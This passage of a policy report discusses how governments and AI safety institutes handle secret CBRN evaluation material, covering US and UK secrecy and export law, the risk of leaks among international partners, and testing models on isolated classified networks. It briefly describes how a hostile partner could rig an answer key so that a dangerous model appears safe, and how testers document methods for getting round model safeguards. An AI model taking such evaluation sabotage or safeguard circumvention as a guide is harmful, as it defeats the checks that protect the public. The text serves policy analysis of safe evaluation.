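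The constitutional position is no clearer. *Progressive* is the only decision to address "born secret" directly, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). It doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed it before the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the doctrine, or on whether the constitutional protection of free speech covers the output of a language model. To ban a publication in advance, the government has to show that publishing it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that judges would want hard evidence of such damage in cases about AI research. Prosecutors also have a reason to avoid such cases, since proving that someone disclosed a secret may mean revealing more of it in court.

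The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) sets the rules on nuclear classification and access permits to expire after five years unless the department extends them. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the department received significant objections. If the rules lapsed, private authors and developers might lose their main protection, the requirement for a written decision, although the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data would remain in force.

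### Unclassified information with legal limits

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a label for unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. Examples include some details of how a nuclear site is guarded, and trade secrets that a company has given to an agency. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, though an agency can bar foreigners from seeing particular documents. The label applies only to information held by the government or on its behalf. It needs an existing legal basis, so an official can't apply it to a grading guide merely because the guide is dangerous.

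Export controls, by contrast, can apply to a private firm's own notes. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, and the Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. Both sets of rules apply to technical information as well as goods. Emailing controlled information to another country is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

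Suppose a biologist in San Francisco has a grading guide that contains controlled know-how for making Agent Q. If she shows it to a French colleague on a work visa, she has exported it to France, even if they work in the same office. Whether she needs a licence depends on the information and on her colleague's nationality, and she could commit an offence by sharing the guide without a required licence. Published information is generally exempt, so she can give him the three journal papers on K. The unpublished guide that connects them to Step 4 may not be exempt. A firm with international staff therefore has to check its test material before deciding who can work on the evaluation, even if none of it is classified.

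Courts have not been very sympathetic to the argument that software is speech and so escapes these rules. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* cites the case of Alavi, an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. He made this argument, but a federal court in Arizona let the charge stand in 2008. It is less clear whether a developer exports anything when its chatbot gives a user abroad an answer containing controlled information, since nobody at the company chose to send the answer or knows what it contains.

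### How secrets lawfully cross borders

Under the Obama administration's order, a US agency that receives classified information from another agency can pass it to a third US agency without asking the originator, unless the originator has marked the document to require permission. Sending it to a foreign government generally requires the originator's consent, unless a statute, a presidential direction or the implementing rules already allow the transfer. The originator's power to decide who else may see its information is called originator control.

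Suppose a US agency gives UK AISI a secret scenario about Agent Q. UK AISI writes 20 questions based on it, and the Japanese institute asks for a copy. If the questions reveal the American secret, UK AISI needs American permission to share them, even though it wrote every word. The same applies in reverse, since the United States must protect a foreign government's information at least as well as that government requires. The order allows lighter handling than for American secrets if that meets the foreign government's requirements, and people without a clearance can then sometimes see the information.

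Governments usually set these terms in bilateral security agreements. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets, to use them only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass them to a third country without consent. The United States signed such agreements with the United Kingdom in 1961 and with Japan in 2007. These agreements allow sharing but don't require it. Members of the International Network would have to exchange secrets through whatever arrangements each pair of governments already has, because the Network isn't a security agreement.

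Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can share Restricted Data with another country only under a special agreement for cooperation that goes before Congress; an ordinary security agreement isn't enough. It can share sensitive weapons design information only with a country that has already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* describes a category for information that has been moved out of Restricted Data and is mainly about the military use of atomic weapons. Officials protect this information at home like other classified information, but the limits on sharing Restricted Data abroad still apply to it.

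The main agreement of this kind is the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. It allows the two governments to exchange classified information on defence planning, nuclear weapon design and potential enemies' nuclear capabilities. Neither may pass the other's information to a third country without authorisation. Some of its provisions originally needed periodic renewal, but the two governments amended the agreement in 2024 so that it continues indefinitely.

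It is doubtful that the 1958 agreement would cover a joint test of a commercial chatbot. Its purpose is mutual defence, and its weapons-design provisions are meant to improve each country's own arsenal. A test might fit under the study of potential enemies' capabilities, though the drafters did not have amateurs using chatbots in mind. In any case, UK AISI would have to go through the existing nuclear defence channels. The agreement does not cover biology or chemistry, so the two countries have to rely on their other arrangements for those fields.

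### The British rules

British officials mark documents OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET under a government policy, but the criminal penalties come from separate laws. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, officials and government contractors commit an offence if they make certain damaging disclosures about defence, intelligence or international relations. The National Security Act 2023 covers people who obtain or disclose protected information for a foreign power. Britain has no general "born secret" law, though the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 bans disclosures that might harm the security of nuclear sites or materials.

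Britain goes further than the United States on some privately held information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, whether or not it is classified. Evaluators presumably have such an excuse. British export law also covers sending controlled technology abroad electronically. It has no general deemed-export rule, but it restricts transfers inside the country when the sender knows or suspects that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

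### Who may see what

The table gives the usual position under US law. Contracts and other laws can add restrictions.

| Type of information | Who may see it | May a developer? | May a foreign institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified information | Cleared people with a need to know | Yes, through cleared staff and approved facilities | With the originator's consent or other legal authority, usually under a security agreement |
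| Restricted Data | Cleared people with a need to know | Only through cleared staff and a government arrangement; ordinary permits exclude weapons design | Only under a special nuclear agreement, such as that of 1958 |
| Controlled unclassified information | People with a lawful government purpose | Yes, if the agency shares it for that purpose | Sometimes, unless the agency bars foreign access |
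| Export-controlled technical information | US citizens and permanent residents; others with a licence or exemption | Yes, but some foreign staff may need a licence | With a licence or exemption |
| Private hazardous information outside these categories | Anyone the holder chooses | Yes | Yes |

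## How cooperation with other countries can leak information

Suppose a biologist at a private firm writes a grading guide for Agent Q that no contract, export control or secrecy rule covers. She is free to send it to a foreign institute that wants to run the same test. Whether she should send it depends on who else might get it and what they could do with it.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at the hardest version of this problem, in which the partner is a rival, as China is to the United States. By cooperation they mean anything from endorsing shared goals, as 27 countries and the EU did at Seoul, to the joint test that the US and British institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model. Signing a statement of goals reveals almost nothing, so the difficulty lies in joint work. They describe four things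 that can go wrong:

- The work could make the most advanced AI models more capable in dangerous ways, whoever owns them.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weapons or infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

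### The four risks in a CBRN evaluation

Joint testing probably does little to make the best models more capable, because an evaluation measures a model without improving it. Bucknall and colleagues mention one exception, benchmark-chasing, in which developers work to raise their scores on a hard test. If two institutes published a difficult set of virology questions, a company that wanted to advertise a good biology model might train towards it, and the model could get better at dangerous tasks as well as harmless ones. Institutes that keep their questions private mostly avoid this. If a test rewards safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with Agent Q, institutes might even want developers to train towards it.

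Helping the rival catch up is a more serious concern, partly because elicitation methods can be reused. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A partner who learns how testers got Condition K from a model that did not readily produce it can also try the method on its own models, for purposes unrelated to weapons.

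A partner can also train a model on the test. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that an evaluation of hacking ability could help someone train that ability into a model. In biology, a developer could have its model answer "Why does Step 4 fail, and what corrects it?" thousands of times, mark every answer with the grading guide, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A guide that gives half marks for L is especially useful because the developer can reward near misses as well as correct answers. A developer who never trains on the questions could still use the model's score to check whether other changes were working.

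It's hard to say how much a rival state would gain. RAND responds to the objection that China's researchers would discover most of the same techniques anyway by arguing that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. The gain in weapons knowledge seems smaller, because a government with its own weapons scientists learns little from a test of what two amateurs could do in a rented laboratory. A terrorist group that got the same file from that government could learn a great deal, so much of the danger depends on whether the file spreads beyond that government.

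Exposing other secrets is the most relevant risk for CBRN evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a study of what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, which might require telling the partner how that infrastructure works. Similarly, a realistic scenario about ordering dangerous DNA would show a partner where a country's checks on such orders are weak. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work on subjects that involve no secrets, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. This is reasonable advice for AI safety in general, but CBRN evaluators can't follow it without giving up their subject. The paper also points to early experiments with test environments that keep the questions private. Running a test in a secure enclave is based on the same idea. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the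 machine's operator can't read its contents.

They think that writing a benchmark together gives partners limited opportunity to do harm, and that joint testing gives them more because they may get privileged access to the test systems and the models. A model with reduced safeguards would be an obvious target. But their view of joint benchmarks seems too relaxed for this field. A hostile partner who helps write the questions can read everyone else's. It could also submit an answer key that marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so that a dangerous model scores low and appears safe. Other experts would probably notice a crude error, though perhaps not on a topic that only the partner's specialists understand.

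Bucknall and colleagues conclude that evaluations and infrastructure are harder areas for cooperation than verification and protocols. They define verification as technical ways of confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The parties can often restrict the check to facts they have agreed to disclose, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, which mostly record what everyone involved already knows. They say that states needn't avoid cooperating on evaluations and infrastructure.

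The ranking also leaves out large differences within each area. Members of the International Network have run a pilot test using Inspect, from the UK's institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's. Sharing general testing software like this probably exposes no secrets, because each institute can load its own questions. Institutes can therefore cooperate quite closely on how to run a CBRN test without sharing the test itself. Lara Thurnherr, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a framework for deciding what to share.

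The paper's introduction names CBRN evaluations as an area where national-security information could leak to partners, but the paper includes no CBRN case study. Its warning is based on reasoning about what partners could do and doesn't show how often they do it. Public records would not reliably show how often such leaks happen either, since a government that suffered one would have good reasons not to announce it.

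### How the information gets out

China doesn't belong to the International Network, and most of the countries that do are on friendly terms with one another. So a partner's carelessness is probably a greater risk to an institute in the Network than a partner's spying.

A partner's staff may deliberately collect information by copying what they have permission to see, or by using a visit to look at what they don't. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of data-centre inspectors who came to check one claim and also noted the hardware and its weaknesses. In a joint CBRN evaluation, a partner that runs the test on its own computers can record every question. A visiting scientist may not need to record anything, because a finding as short as "K fixes Step 4" is easy to remember. She will still know it when she goes home, even if an agreement forbids her to use it.

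**Onward sharing.** Information can leak even when nobody means any harm. An institute might receive the grading guide and ask a national laboratory for a second opinion. The laboratory then consults a contractor, and the ministry wants a copy for a briefing. Each request is sensible, but by the third copy the guide may be with someone who doesn't know why the sender was worried about it. Originator control is supposed to prevent this for classified information. The guide for Agent Q is unclassified, so it is protected only by the terms the sender wrote into the agreement, and only as far as the recipients remember them.

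A partner can be honest and discreet and still have poor computer security. A thief will look for the copy that is easiest to steal. If the sender keeps sensitive material on an isolated network but the partner keeps a copy on an office laptop, the sender's precautions do very little to prevent the theft.

Even without answers, a list of questions can show where experts think the difficulties lie. A partner that receives several versions of the list can learn more by comparing them. Suppose the March version covers Routes 1 and 2, and the September version adds 15 questions about Route 3. The partner can guess that the sender learned something about Route 3 over the summer, perhaps from an informant in a group that was trying it. If that group heard about the guess, the informant would be in danger. Requests for questions can also reveal the recipient's secrets. An institute that asks only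 for tests on Agent Q reveals to its partner that it is worried about that agent.

Precautions against one of these leaks may do nothing to prevent another. Encryption makes theft harder, but the partner still has to read the questions and can draw conclusions from them. A stricter agreement should reduce onward sharing by partners who intend to honor it, but will have little effect on one who signed it to collect secrets.

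### What each extra recipient adds

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how the risk grows. Let p be the chance that any one recipient leaks the guide within a year, so that the chance it doesn't is 1 − p. Assume also that the recipients are independent, meaning that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of n recipients leaks is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one leak is:

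1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, an invented value, the chance of a leak with two recipients is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With ten recipients it is about 18%. The risk also grows over time, because a dangerous guide is still dangerous after a year. If ten recipients each keep the guide for five years, with the same 2% chance every year, the chance of at least one leak is about 64%.

Recipients probably don't all have the same p, because institutes differ in staff, money and experience with secrets. Suppose that nine of the ten have a 1% chance of leaking and the tenth has a 10% chance. The total chance of a leak is again about 18%. Leaving out a careful institute would lower it only to about 17%, while leaving out the careless one would halve it to about 9%. Helping the careless institute become as secure as the others would work almost as well, lowering the total to about 10%. On these numbers,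 a sender should spend more effort on checking and improving its weakest partner than on keeping the list short.

The formula also assumes that recipients leak independently of each other, which is doubtful, so it can overstate or understate the risk. If all ten institutes store the guide with the same software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance of a leak is 2% whether there are two recipients or ten, so the formula overstates the risk. But p may increase with the number of recipients. A spy can more easily hear about a file that ten institutes hold. If it leaks, the sender will also struggle to find out who was responsible, which gives each recipient less reason to be careful.

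The sender may not know how many organisations have the guide. If five recipients each pass it to three others, 20 organisations have it. With a 2% chance that any one of them leaks it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 33%. A sender who counted only the five original recipients would have estimated about 10%.

The formula also treats an institute that receives nothing as having nothing to leak, which is often wrong in biology. An institute that can't get the guide for Agent Q may hire its own experts to write one, so ten institutes that refuse to share could end up with ten separate guides to Step 4. Each guide could leak, and some of the authors might have little practice in protecting sensitive information. Withholding the guide therefore reduces the risk by less than the formula suggests. For Device N, refusing to share does limit the number of places that hold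 the answer, because the answer depends on classified knowledge.

### Reasons to cooperate anyway

The strongest reason to cooperate is that the danger crosses borders, so no government can manage it alone. Bucknall and colleagues add that shared methods let countries understand and build on one another's results without each repeating the whole evaluation. They also think cooperation is especially useful for testing models in several languages. This could matter for CBRN safeguards, since a filter that catches a question about Agent Q in English might miss it in Korean or Swahili, and the British and American institutes may have no one who can check.

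Working with a rival is harder to justify, but there are Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. The United States was better off if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident or without orders. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons themselves.

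Parts of an AI safety programme might work in the same way. If a foreign developer learned how to train a model to refuse weapons questions, everyone else would probably be safer. A CBRN grading guide fits the analogy poorly, because an attacker could use it directly, while a lock is useful mainly to someone who has a weapon to protect. A filter is somewhere in between, because its general design may be harmless but a working copy reveals what it blocks.

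Even a purely protective device can have bad effects. RAND recounts that US policymakers decided against giving Pakistan permissive action links partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to ready for launch. Good CBRN tests could similarly give a developer the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back. This would be a poor reason to keep a developer ignorant of its own model's dangers, but the benefit of sharing does depend on what the partner does with the result.

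### The Joint Verification Experiment

The closest precedent for a joint evaluation is a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. In 1974 the two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, but they couldn't agree on how to check compliance. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both sides' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with this problem. They agreed on two test explosions, one in Nevada in August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. Both sides would measure the yield at each site.

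Before the experiment, the two governments each gave the other detailed data on five large explosions they had conducted since 1978. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* reports that the Soviet Union had never provided such data before. The treaty's verification arrangements also covered data on the boundaries and geology of the test areas, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). Scientists need the geological data because the same explosion sends different shock waves through different kinds of ground.

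The bomb's design could stay secret because the instruments sat outside the device. CORRTEX, the method the United States favoured, used a cable in a separate hole roughly 50 feet away, as *Test ban compliance* explains. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the visitors could work out the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without looking inside the device.

The verification rules that followed made this routine. Under the protocol in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), the country conducting a standard test drills the second hole about 11 metres from the first. The visitors install and operate their own equipment in it while the hosts watch, and the hosts may enter the visitors' cable channels only while the visitors watch. This let each side trust the measurement without having to trust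 the other side's instruments. For a standard test in a vertical hole, the container holding the explosive can be at most 12 metres long and 3 metres across, and the protocol defines it only as a container or covering for one or more nuclear explosives.

On the day of the second explosion, the US government claimed in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiment had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX. The statement was also meant to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the method, so it isn't neutral. Van der Vink and Paine credit the negotiations with producing new procedures and useful precedents. But they also argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring, which measures explosions from the tremors they cause, to keep testing going. Governments could likewise exaggerate the faults of a less intrusive AI test,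 either to demand more access or to avoid an agreement.

The two countries brought the treaty into force in December 1990, so the experiment is good evidence that rivals can test something secret together, but weaker evidence that they could do so with a CBRN evaluation. A bomb's yield is a single physical quantity that visitors can measure from outside with their own equipment. A model's score is hard to interpret without seeing the questions, which are a large part of the secret in a CBRN evaluation. A partner that sees only "8 out of 10" has to trust the sender's claim that the test was hard.

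A leak would also have different consequences. The United States and the Soviet Union already had large nuclear arsenals, and each had its own reasons to keep weapon designs away from everyone else. A leaked guide to Agent Q would be most dangerous in the hands of people who have no such weapon and no government to restrain them. The 1988 tests also involved only two parties, each of which owned the device it was testing, while a joint AI evaluation may involve ten institutes and a private company that owns the model.

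Two institutes could follow the precedent more modestly by copying just the calibration. They could test the same model on a harmless subject, compare their methods and scores, and find out why they disagree. Each could then run its own secret questions internally and have more reason to believe the other's summary. The comparison would show whether the partner knew how to run a test, though it wouldn't prove that the partner's secret questions were good.

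Several participants thought that the main benefit in 1988 was getting to know the other side. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, valued the contact with American physicists more than the monitoring techniques. RAND draws a similar lesson from permissive action links, concluding that earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union and that the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. RAND recommends building such contacts with Chinese AI experts now, on subjects that reveal little technical knowledge, such as risk management and incident reporting. China already requires incident reporting in its AI regulations, so the United States might also learn from these exchanges.

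These contacts can continue when official ones stop. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, says strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese engagement on the subject. But in July 2026 it held a two-day meeting of experts from both countries at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing, which the two governments opened together in 2016.

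## Deciding what to share with foreign institutes

An institute that wants to work with foreign partners still has to decide whether to send them each document. Members of the International Network promised at its founding to share test results, research findings and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each member. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to make that decision. Thurnherr wrote for the British and American institutes, which have more direct access to information than other members because leading AI companies are based in their countries.

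### Thurnherr's procedure

Thurnherr begins with the benefits of sharing, which might build trust between institutes, help smaller ones do more, or bring members closer to agreement on risks and standards. Agreement helps companies, which would otherwise face different demands in every country, and gives them less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. If sharing a document would bring none of these benefits, there is no reason to risk it.

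If sharing would help, the institute asks whether the document contains sensitive or proprietary information. A company that learns its secrets have been shared among ten governments may stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers can't make it continue. The institute also asks whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or increase national-security risks, for instance by making misuse easier.

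If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the document with the whole Network by default. If the answers are unclear, it decides case by case, based on its country's priorities. If the risks are clear, it withholds the document from the Network for now but may still give it to a trusted ally. Thurnherr calls these three groups "no brainers", the "gray area" and "high trust" information.

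### Four documents from one CBRN test

Suppose an institute has tested Model X, which its developer hasn't released yet, on questions about Agent Q. A partner asks for the reporting standard, the test software, the elicitation method and the result.

The reporting standard is a form on which testers record the model version, the number of attempts at each question and whether the safeguards were on. It contains no company secrets and would be useless to a thief. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards by default, which seems right for CBRN as long as the form is general. A form with ten boxes for Step 4 and one for every other step, for example, could reveal that Step 4 is especially important.

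She would also share test software such as Inspect by default. For a CBRN test, though, the institute has to remove the test's contents before sending the software. A working copy of the Agent Q test, for example, includes the grading guide in its instructions for the language model that marks the answers.

It is harder to decide whether to share the elicitation method, which again involved a search tool and training on 300 worked examples. The method could help a thief as well as a partner, so Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the gray area. The institute could probably tell any member that it had trained the model on worked examples, but it should keep the 300 examples to itself because a human reader would learn from them too.

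Model X got Step 4 right in 8 of 10 attempts. Before the model's release, Thurnherr would withhold this result from the Network, and perhaps share it with one ally, because it reveals information about an unannounced product to competitors. After release, she would move it into the gray area.

### Where the categories are too coarse

Once Model X is released, the company has less reason to keep its weapons score secret, but the security reason for secrecy gets stronger. An attacker can then get access to the model, and can use the score to choose it over other products. A CBRN institute would do better to track the two reasons separately and to treat the score as hazardous until the developer has fixed the problem.

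Thurnherr's category of "detailed evaluation methods" can include both test tasks and elicitation methods. It therefore groups the questions about Agent Q, which an institute should normally withhold, with general advice on wording a prompt, which an institute can usually share. She acknowledges that her categories are too general, and notes that evaluation results on one topic might be much more sensitive than on another.

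The procedure also assumes that the institute is free to decide whether to share. If the threat scenario came from another government's secret report, originator control may require the institute to ask that government first. For CBRN material, the institute therefore has to establish whether it can legally share before it considers Thurnherr's other questions.

Her advice depends on conditions she expects to change. For example, if the British and American institutes gained the power to demand information from companies, they would have less need to keep those companies happy and could share more of what they learn, although a grading guide for Agent Q would be no safer to share.

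### What the Network has tested together

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes avoided most of these decisions in their first joint test by using only public material. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, in October and November 2024. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K, which contains primary-school maths problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions; and MMMLU, a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. They knew at least the first two were probably too easy for current models, but wanted to practise working together.

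The teams' scores differed even on GSM8K, a test of primary-school maths. Singapore first measured 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

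Scores on the reading test varied more, from an F1 of 73.3 for the UK to 82.7 for the United States. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The teams had deliberately varied their prompts to see how much difference it made. The American team had spent more time improving its prompts and had asked the model to reason before answering.

Differences of this size would matter in a CBRN test. If governments had agreed to require stronger safeguards at a score of 93%, the other two teams' results would have triggered them, but Singapore's first result would not. The teams found the cause by sharing complete transcripts. In a test on Agent Q, those transcripts would contain the solution to Step 4, but a CBRN institute that withheld them could not use the same method.

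UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the Network's third, larger exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and on agents that leak sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The UK led the other, on hacking, using two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. UK AISI lists every member except the United States as a participant, and identifies the models only by the letters A to F. Hiding the models' names would also be a useful precaution in a CBRN test, because an attacker couldn't tell which model had scored well.

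Other parts of the exercise would be harder to copy. Two language models graded the agents in Singapore's part, and they disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they graded too leniently. People therefore still have to read the transcripts, and for Agent Q the readers would have to be specialists whom the sender trusts. Six members also translated the material into their own languages, and in a CBRN test the translators would have to see the questions.

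Neither exercise tested CBRN capabilities. Between these two, the Network held its second exercise in February 2025. UK AISI mentions it only briefly, in connection with conversational tasks, and doesn't say whether any of those tasks concerned weapons.

Besides secrecy, the risk that models will learn the questions is an obstacle to a joint CBRN test. Scale AI keeps its DualChem questions private to prevent this, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for the same reason. An institute that accepts this argument has a reason to keep even harmless questions from its partners.

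### The Network's guide

*Best Practice* (July 2026), the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers little help with these decisions. It has no section on confidentiality and doesn't cover classified information, hazardous answers or what members may send one another. It says evaluators can keep a benchmark's questions or answers private, but the only reason it gives is to stop them getting into training data and inflating scores.

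This is partly because members wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, often for businesses, and left out the work that involves most CBRN secrets: red-teaming, assessments that need specialist knowledge, uplift studies and the writing of new tests. The Network had already moved in this direction in December 2025, when it took its present name and, according to the UK government, renewed its focus on the science of measurement.

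A CBRN tester who followed the guide would still produce some very sensitive records. Members recommend that evaluators keep full logs of what the model wrote and how the marker graded it, and document any method they used to get round the model's safeguards and how well it worked. This is good practice when testing a customer-service chatbot, but for Agent Q the records would contain correct answers and instructions for getting more. The guide contains no advice on who may read them.

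The guide shows how much members can safely publish about elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for manual experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Any institute can apply this method to its own secret questions without showing them to anyone.

### Closer work between the UK and the United States

The British and American institutes had planned to work together before the Network first met. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) quotes a British government description of their 2024 agreement. They planned to build a common approach to safety testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. They later tested OpenAI's o1 together. OpenAI hasn't published o1's weights, so the test needed more cooperation from the developer than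 the Network's pilot with Llama.

The passage Belfield quotes doesn't specify any subjects for the joint tests. He expected CBRN and cybersecurity to be a main focus of the institutes' work on the next generation of models, and thought they would at least share the results with partners in confidence. He also expected institutes to want to exchange collections of potentially dangerous model answers, which would require them to set up secure systems. In Thurnherr's terms, such a collection would be an obvious candidate for sharing with one ally but not with the other eight members.

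Anthropic promised both institutes its lightly redacted report on Claude Opus 4.5, so neither has to send it to the other or ask a government for permission to share it. But Anthropic chooses who receives the report, so the other members of the Network aren't entitled to a copy. Anthropic also writes the report, so the two institutes still need their own tests if they want to check its findings.

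### Talks between the United States and China

The United States has also opened talks with China, which isn't in the Network. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety. In September they announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

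In November, shortly before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Reports of the summit don't mention such an exchange. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* quotes President Trump as saying that he and President Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* had urged the two presidents to start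 work on AI and bioweapons, but none of these reports describes CBRN testing as part of the talks.

An exchange of testing practices could be safe but achieve little. American officials could share the Network's guide without losing anything, because anyone in China can already download it. Anything more detailed, such as an elicitation method, could help a rival improve its own models. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told WFTV that trust between the United States and China is very low and that neither has much incentive to restrict itself if it doubts the other will do the same.

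The incident channel might raise the secrecy problem sooner. Suppose American officials learn that a chatbot has helped someone get past Step 4. If they tell Chinese officials exactly what the chatbot explained, they reveal Condition K. They could instead name the model and say that it gave serious help with a biological weapon, which would be enough for the Chinese officials to start looking for similar cases. Thurnherr lists definitions of AI incidents among the things to share by default. If the two governments agreed in advance on a definition and a short list of what an alert should contain, officials wouldn't have to work this out during an emergency.

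### The cost to everyone else

Institutes outside the closest partnerships often have to accept results they can't check. For example, the Kenyan institute might receive a one-line summary from a partner saying "Model X gives no significant help with Agent Q." This might be true, but the partner would report the same thing if its testers had given up too early or if a length limit had cut off the model's reasoning. Without more information, the institute can rely on the summary, ignore it, or write its own test, which would create another set of dangerous questions to guard.

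Withholding results can also harm the institute that withholds them. In 2024 the three teams knew that something was wrong because their scores differed. An institute that never compares its CBRN results with anyone else's gets no such warning and may keep trusting a faulty test for years.

Sharing everything wouldn't solve this, because institutes that all use the same questions will all make the same mistakes. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" for this reason, and thinks several institutes should examine some methods and results separately. Belfield suggests institutes might specialise, for example with one concentrating on biology. This would keep the most dangerous questions in fewer places, but the other institutes would have no biology results of their own to compare with its findings.

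The case for withholding grading guides and transcripts from most members still seems strong, but there is much less reason to withhold the test conditions. The partner could tell Kenya how many attempts the model had at each question, how long its answers could be, which kinds of tools it had and how many hours the testers spent on elicitation. None of this would reveal much about Agent Q. Kenya still couldn't confirm the result, but it could tell if the test had involved too little time or effort to support it.

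## Testing models inside classified and isolated systems

If a government can't share its test questions with an AI developer, it can ask the developer for a copy of the model. Testers install the copy on a classified network with no internet connection, so the developer never sees the questions and outsiders can't read the answers. The US government has tested models for nuclear risk this way since 2024. The method is especially suited to nuclear weapons evaluations, because the questions, answers and scoring may all be secret.

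### From installation to finding

Before NNSA can test whether a model can help someone design a nuclear device, it needs an accredited network. To accredit one, a security official checks its defences, formally accepts the remaining risk, and sets the highest classification level it may hold. Approval for Top Secret material doesn't automatically cover Restricted Data, which has its own rules. The network also needs enough specialised chips to run a large model. Staff then bring in the model's weights on a disk or over a one-way link, which lets files into the network but not out.

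On an isolated network, a physicist with a clearance can ask a model directly how to solve a specific problem in the design of a device. If she asked on the website of the company that developed the model, the company could learn that the problem matters. On the isolated network, she can also add secret background and press the model when an answer is nearly right. When an answer is correct, she can tell the colleague beside her, but she couldn't safely tell the company.

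Prompts and transcripts stay on the classified network. Staff usually treat everything there as classified until someone has reviewed it, even an answer the model assembled from public sources. The same applies to the model itself if testers modify it. If they train it on classified reports to see how much more it can do, the new weights may contain classified information, and they can't be given to the developer.

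The physicist then drafts a finding: "Model X solved Problem 3 in 8 of 10 attempts, using Method K." A classification officer checks each part against a classification guide, which lists topics and how secret each one is. She strikes out Method K because it is the answer, and Problem 3 because it shows where the difficulty is. The score means very little without those details, so she may remove it too.

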